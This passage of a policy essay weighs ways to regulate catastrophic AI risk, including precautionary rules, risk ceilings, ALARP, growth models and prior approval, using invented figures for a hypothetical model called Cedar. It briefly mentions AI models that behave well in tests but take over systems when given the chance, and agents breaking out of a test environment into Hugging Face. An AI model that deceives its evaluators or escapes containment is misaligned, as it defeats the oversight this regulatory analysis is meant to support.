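Waiting is better by 80. If people could undo the disaster at a cost of 100, training now would be worth 0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 100 = 125, and the company should go ahead. The chance of failure is 10% in both cases, so the reason to delay in the first case is that the failure is permanent.

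A pause has this value only if somebody uses it to learn. If the year of tests reveals nothing, waiting is worth 35 − 20 = 15, which is worse than training now. A government that orders a pause because extinction is irreversible should therefore say what it expects to find out and who will do the work.

For the worst dangers, informative evidence may arrive only with the disaster. Weitzman made this point about global warming, where experience provides little evidence about the effects of temperatures that no human society has faced. Tests of AI models have a similar limit, since a model might behave well in every test and fail only when it has a chance to take over systems that no evaluator would let it touch. Smaller incidents, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, provide some evidence, but it is uncertain how far it applies to much more capable models.

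Warren faced the same difficulty. He considered appointing independent experts but decided they would only add to the conflicting opinions. After reading all the sworn statements, he concluded that wise and patriotic people could hold "diametrically opposite opinions" on the danger.

The restricted side can suffer permanent losses too, such as when a patient dies while a useful medical model is on hold. Warren was also too confident that people can always overthrow a dictator, because a government that alone controlled the most capable AI might be very hard to remove. Extinction is still worse, since survivors of a long tyranny have a chance to end it. But because both sides may face irreversible losses, a judge cannot settle a case merely by observing that one side does.

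A defender of balancing can partly repair this failure by grading permanent losses as more serious or by adding the option value of waiting to the government's side. These changes work when more information becomes available over time. Otherwise, no version of the formula can supply the missing evidence, and neither can any other method that requires evidence about the particular danger before allowing action.

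### What the repairs leave unsettled

The repairs can be combined for the six-month pause. Suppose severity and evidence are each graded on a nine-point scale, and the pause has a severity of 16 and extinction a severity of 256. Suppose also that business freedom has an abstract weight of 2 and life a weight of 4. Then W = (16 × 2) / (256 × 4 × R), where R is the reliability of the evidence for extinction.

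| Evidence that the next model could cause extinction | R | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false, middle of the range | 1/128 | 4 | The pause fails |
| Not evidently false, top of the range | 1/64 | 2 | The pause fails |
| Plausible, bottom of the range | 1/32 | 1 | The legislature may choose |
| Plausible, middle of the range | 1/16 | 1/2 | The pause stands |

The repaired formula distinguishes extinction from an accident and ranks life above trade. Yet two judges can reach opposite verdicts if their ratings of the evidence differ by two grades, and the evidence is what experts disagree about most. If business freedom had a weight of 4 instead of 2, every value of W would double, and the pause would also fail at the bottom of the plausible range.

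A court can refine the crude scale by adding grades and a factor for probability, and a legislature can address risks that accumulate across releases by reviewing the releases together. The remaining questions are how much a remote chance of extinction should count and what to do when decisive evidence cannot arrive in time. Balancing does not answer them, because a judge needs the answers before weighing the two sides. A judge who chooses the answers during a dispute already knows which side each one would help.

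## Precaution, risk limits and rules set in advance

A legislature can settle these questions before a dispute begins, while it does not yet know which company the answers will hurt. It can adopt a precautionary rule, cap the risk, rely on an economic calculation, or require developers to get approval in advance. An example with invented numbers shows how far these methods agree.

Alder's developer is deciding whether to train the model's successor, Cedar, now or wait. The payoffs are the same as before, but this time nobody knows how likely Cedar is to be dangerous. A year of tests again lowers the payoff by 20 and shows whether Cedar is safe to train.

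| Option | If Cedar is safe | If Cedar is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Train now | 150 | −1,000 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 130 | −20 |
| Never train | 0 | 0 |

### The least bad worst case

A precautionary principle allows or requires action against a grave threat before anyone has proved the threat is real. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at the 1998 Wingspread conference went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts. Neither version specifies which precaution a regulator should choose.

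Decision theorists have a more exact rule, called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This requires no probabilities. The worst outcomes of the three options for Cedar are −1,000, −20 and 0, so a company that followed maximin would never train the model. That seems excessive, because the company would give up a possible gain of 130 to avoid a possible loss of 20.

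The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he took from Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable information about the probabilities.
- The people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

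Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats Gardiner's example of a choice between two gambles. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should choose the $50 gamble, because the extra $50 is not worth the chance of getting shot.

Gardiner's conditions support testing Cedar over training it immediately, since the company would give up only 20 of a possible 150 and might otherwise kill everyone. They do not support a permanent ban over testing, because a ban would give up 130 that people presumably care about.

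This conclusion holds only if the tests never miss a dangerous model. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel lists certainty that the precaution will prevent the catastrophe as one of Gardiner's conditions. If the tests can miss a dangerous model, the worst outcome of testing first becomes −1,020, slightly worse than the worst outcome of training now. Strict maximin would then favor training now, even if the tests caught 99% of dangerous models. Most AI safety measures only make disaster less likely, and a rule that ignores probabilities gives no weight to that reduction.

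Some theorists prefer a rule called minimax regret, under which people compare each option with the best choice in hindsight and pick the one that could fall short by the least. Training Cedar now could leave the company 1,000 short, testing 20 short, and never training 150 short, so under this rule the company should test. Counting lost benefits is an improvement, but the rule has the same problem with tests that can fail.

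Requiring outcomes to be realistic keeps invented dangers out of the decision. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster likewise holds that a doom scenario must be minimally plausible before it justifies precautions. OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test environment, so a model's escape is realistic. Experts disagree about whether extinction could follow, and Gardiner's conditions do not specify what a regulator should do while that disagreement lasts.

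### Sunstein's version for catastrophes

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a looser rule. He argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters even when it is unlikely. Politicians also put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. For some dangers, nobody can assign a probability at all, which is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight.

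In the 2024 essay, Sunstein adds that a regulator should ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people would lose if the government eliminated that worst case. A regulator can often answer both questions without knowing the probabilities. For example, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Maximin would require a ban, but Sunstein thinks a regulator could reasonably risk such a small loss.

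Sunstein rejects the criticism that only someone with an infinite fear of risk would follow maximin, because it assumes that people know the probabilities when they don't. He gives more weight to the objection that maximin can require large sacrifices. A society that spent heavily to eliminate each of 20 uncertain catastrophes might have nothing left to deal with an extremely bad hazard that had a 90% chance of happening. He also says that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

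Sunstein accepts that total uncertainty is rare and that regulators can often at least put a range on a probability. They can then use breakeven analysis to find the probability at which the best choice changes. For Cedar, training now is better than testing only if the chance of danger is below 2%, and testing is better than a permanent ban as long as the chance is below about 87%. If experts' estimates all fall between 5% and 50%, Cedar should test, even if the experts don't agree on a number.

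Breakeven analysis also works when tests are imperfect. If the tests missed one dangerous model in ten, the 2% would barely change and the 87% would fall to 52%. The company should still test Cedar at any probability within the experts' range. Breakeven analysis is a better guide than maximin when the probability of danger has a believable range, but it can't help when the range runs from almost zero to near certainty.

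### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein is also the best-known critic of stronger precautionary principles. He argues that a rule against any action that might endanger health, safety or the environment forbids regulation too, because regulation carries risks of its own. If Cedar is delayed, patients it would have helped cure might die, so the rule would forbid both training the model and delaying it.

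Defenders answer that he attacks a version hardly anyone holds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the harms of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Both points are true, but they don't explain what to do when the precaution itself carries a severe danger. Steel shows that a higher standard of evidence doesn't solve the problem either, because the evidence for the precaution's side effects may also meet it.

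Steel's own solution is to require consistency, meaning that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Suppose the version is "restrict anything that might cost lives." It restricts both training Cedar and delaying it, so it can justify neither. If the version is instead "restrict anything with a scientifically plausible route to human extinction," it restricts training, and it can justify a year of tests because the tests are unlikely to cause extinction. Where several precautions pass, Steel prefers the least burdensome, which he calls efficiency, so tests that reliably protect people are better than a permanent ban.

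This is a good reply to the charge that precaution always contradicts itself, but whether the principle allows a particular precaution still depends on the facts. If delaying Cedar would let a reckless rival finish a similar model first, the delay could also plausibly lead to extinction, so the same version of the principle forbids it. The principle could still allow a delay that bound both companies.

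Steel raises another objection, that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Nearly every decision rule recommends a cheap precaution that is certain to prevent a catastrophe, but regulators need help deciding on expensive precautions that might fail.

### A ceiling on risk

Under a risk limit, nobody may train or release a model unless the chance that it causes a catastrophe is below a fixed number. The regulator does not weigh the benefits, so a developer cannot justify a higher risk by promising a more valuable product.

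Nuclear regulators have long experience with numerical risk limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for an accident that seriously damages a reactor's core is a chance of no more than one in 10,000 a year. If about 400 reactors worldwide each had exactly that risk, we would expect one such accident every 25 years. People can compare this with the record of five power reactor cores melting, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Engineers could learn from each accident because most of the world was unharmed.

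A limit of one in 10,000 would be far too high for the risk of extinction. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody directly, while a one-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. A much lower limit would be easier to defend morally but even harder to check.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains that the probability of harm from AI is hard to estimate because analysts must first decide which event they are measuring. Suppose each conversation with a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious harm. If people hold a billion such conversations a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm that year is about 63%.

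Nobody can measure how often an event occurs if it has never happened. An analyst who relies only on observed frequencies might give an AI-assisted bioweapon a probability of zero, while one who starts from a prior estimate would give a higher figure. Testing is of limited help. By a statistical rule of thumb, a company needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and even then the result covers only conditions like those in the tests.

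Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever definition or method puts their system in a lower risk category. A company that treats "never observed" as "impossible" even has a reason to collect less data. They recommend requiring companies to report estimates under several interpretations. A regulator could also use the highest of these estimates, so that developers gain from reducing the uncertainty.

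It would probably be better to cap something measurable, such as how often a model breaks out of a sealed test system when specialists help it try. That rate is not the probability of extinction, but an outsider can repeat the test and catch a company that misreports the result.

### How much reduction is enough?

A ceiling gives a developer no reason to reduce a risk that is already just below it. The British safety principle that Novelli and colleagues drew on addresses this by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive's guidance, developed for nuclear power, treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, an operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction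 in risk.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had stricter wording, which would have required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no mention of cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, trace the phrase to rules on medical devices, where in 2010 the Commission had objected to a standard that let manufacturers consider costs. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risks. Some consultants told their clients to keep the cost calculations in a separate document.

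Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that the stricter wording was less trustworthy in practice. Manufacturers still had to stop reducing risk at some point, and they tended to stop at the "state of the art", which often meant existing industry practice. They preferred ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") because it requires a company to give reasons for stopping, and its test of gross disproportion still favours safety. The weakest point of their proposal is that companies would make these judgments about their own products, so Fraser and Bello y Villarino also wanted regulators and affected groups to have a say.

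The final act requires providers to reduce risk "as far as technically feasible", which is close to the European Parliament's proposed wording, and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. This rule covers high-risk systems such as hiring software. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

The choice between the two standards matters much less for extinction than for limited harms, such as a coding assistant that sometimes deletes files. Suppose a safety measure would lower the chance that Cedar kills everyone by one in a million. That would save 8,000 expected lives, worth $80 billion if the regulator values each life at $10 million. Hardly any measure would cost grossly more than that, so ALARP would require nearly everything that is technically possible. The developer would instead argue that the measure does not lower the risk at all, and neither standard provides a way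 to settle that dispute.

### Severity before probability

Gasiola and colleagues propose that regulators first sort AI systems by how severe their harm could be, then estimate probabilities only for those above a severity threshold. They argue that the AI Act already implies this approach, since some of its bans apply regardless of how often the harm would happen.

Ranking risks by severity multiplied by probability can put a rare disaster below a smaller but likelier harm. Suppose one system has a 50% chance of a harm rated 10, and another has a one-in-1,000 chance of a harm rated 1,000. The expected harms are 5 and 1, so a regulator who multiplied would examine the first system before the second, while one who considered severity first would start with the second. If the probability of disaster turned out to be very low, the regulator could relax the rules, perhaps by replacing a ban with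 compulsory safeguards.

Cedar would go into the strictest group, and its developer could not escape scrutiny merely because nobody could put a number on the risk. Gasiola and colleagues were writing about fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, and extending their idea to extinction creates a problem because someone can describe a route from almost any technology to disaster. The regulator would need to apply Gardiner's requirement of realism before ranking severity, or the strictest group would fill with imaginary dangers. Sorting by severity first works well for deciding which models to examine, but it does not determine how much risk to accept.

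### Growth, delay and survival

Economists have tried to calculate how much risk would be worthwhile. Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction in every year that people use it. People should keep using it as long as:

g > δ × v

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life compared with a year's consumption. Jones starts with v at 6, so the right side is 6% and people should begin. As they get richer, v rises, because extra income matters less to them and survival matters more. They should stop when v reaches 10. The result depends heavily on γ, which measures how fast extra income loses its value.

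| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Economists use all three values of γ, yet one justifies a one-in-three chance of extinction and another a one-in-50 chance. A small change in the danger also reverses the answer. If the yearly chance of extinction were 2%, the right side would start at 12%, and people should never begin.

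Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also lengthens their lives, because extra years lose value more slowly than extra income. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only the interests of people alive now, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. If people have an average of 40 years left and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

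Bostrom argues that waiting is worthwhile while safety research is making fast progress. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment.

His argument depends on how much a delay would lower the chance of extinction and on whether future generations count. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay loses roughly 60 million lives. If the year of work lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, it saves about 400 million expected lives, so the delay is clearly worthwhile. If it lowers the chance only to 9.5%, it saves about 40 million, and the delay is not worthwhile. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay, because extinction prevents all those lives while a delay mostly postpones benefits.

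Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) studies how fast businesses should adopt a technology while society is still learning whether it can cause a disaster. It finds that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up. Surprisingly, it also finds that if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption.

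A simplified example shows how this can happen. An old technology yields 100. A new one yields 200 but has a 20% chance of a disaster that loses six times its yield, so adopting it changes the expected outcome by 200 − 100 − 0.2 × 1,200 = −140. For a better version that yields 300, the change is an even worse −160. If experience then lowers the chance of disaster to 10%, the change becomes −20 for the first version and 20 for the better one, making the better one worth adopting.

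Acemoglu and Lensman also find that businesses adopt new technology too fast when others bear part of the damage. A single rule for all industries helps but usually does not fully correct this, so a regulator might allow a model in translation years before allowing it in power grids. Their argument works for dangers that give some warning and leave time to respond, but it is much weaker for Cedar if the first clear evidence of danger would be extinction.

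An official could therefore reach either answer about Cedar from defensible assumptions, by changing γ, the yearly risk, the gain in lifespan, the weight given to future people, or how much a delay would improve safety. The models are most useful for identifying which of these assumptions people disagree about. The effect of a delay on safety is the most practical to investigate, because a company that requests or opposes a delay can say what research would be done during it.

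### Approval in advance

A prior approval rule combines parts of these methods. Nobody may train or release a model above a fixed threshold until an independent authority approves it, and the developer must show that the risk is below a set limit. For models below the threshold, courts and regulators use ordinary balancing.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the evidence on Cedar is consistent with a risk anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. Neither the government nor the developer can prove which side of the limit Cedar is on, so the training goes ahead if the government must prove that Cedar exceeds the limit, and waits if the developer must prove that Cedar is below it.

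Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense because the developer knows its model best and decides how thoroughly to study it. If the government has to prove danger, a developer can benefit from not looking for it. But no developer could prove that nothing will ever go wrong, so the law should specify what counts as enough, such as showing that the model fails a list of dangerous tasks and that its containment withstands several weeks of attack by outside specialists. In the United States, a court might object to this burden if it treated releasing a model as speech.

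Approval before release would not have covered the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, so the most dangerous models need approval before training as well. There is no finished model to test at that stage, but the authority can check the security of the computers and set points at which training must stop for tests. Cedar's developer might train the model until it has used a quarter of the planned computing power, and continue once the model passes the tests.

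The threshold has to use something that people know in advance. Computing power is a poor guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. The authority could therefore use computing power to decide who must apply, and test results to decide how strict the conditions are. A small model with unexpected abilities would still fall below the threshold, so the authority would also need the power to require developers of such models to apply.

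By setting the rule in advance, legislators can fix one limit for the whole industry and count every approved model against it. However, the rule will sometimes delay a harmless model because it is large. Courts would still have to ask whether the scheme as a whole was proportionate, but they would not have to reconsider the chance of extinction in every dispute.

### Competing catastrophes

Approval rules can create dangers as grave as those they prevent. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein warned that sometimes every option may lead to irreversible harm, and that regulation itself can cause such harm.

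A government that can withhold approval or order a shutdown could use that power against its opponents. In the worst case, a leader might switch off every advanced model except those that serve the government. Published criteria help, because an official who refuses approval has to name the test the model failed. Vague criteria such as "the public interest" would remove most of this protection. The time limits and review proposed earlier for shutdown orders should also apply to approval decisions.

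Approval could also concentrate control. If the process costs hundreds of millions of dollars, only the richest companies will be able to afford it, and a few executives could end up controlling the most powerful AI models. Exempting the government's own models would be worse, because a government that became tyrannical would have the only unchecked system. The authority can reduce these risks by paying for part of the testing and applying the same limits to government models. But spreading control conflicts with preventing accidents, because each additional developer of dangerous models makes an accident more likely.

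The danger from a less careful rival depends on whom the rule binds. Suppose only the first company to finish matters. Cedar has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a reckless rival's model has a 10% chance, and approval would halve the risk of any model it covers.

| Rule | Chance that Cedar is first | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No approval rule | 70% | 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4% |
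| Rule binds only Cedar's developer | 20% | 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2% |
| Rule binds both companies | 70% | 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2% |

The one-sided rule nearly doubles the danger because the delay lets the rival take the lead. It would reduce the danger only if Cedar still had at least about a 62% chance of finishing first. Developers who warn about foreign rivals therefore have a valid argument, but it depends on the size of the lead, the length of the delay and the rival's carelessness, and they should provide evidence for all three. A government can weaken the argument by applying the rule to every model sold in its market and seeking agreements with other countries. A clause that suspended the rule whenever a rival came close would have the same weakness as Anthropic's revised policy on pausing.

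Delaying a model can lead to deaths it would have prevented. This is a good reason to keep the threshold high, so that a specialised model for designing medicines does not wait in the same queue as Cedar, and to give the authority enough staff and a deadline. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would reward a company for submitting more documents than anyone could read. The law could instead let the developer ask a court to order a decision, and let hospitals use the model under supervision if it has already passed the tests for that use.
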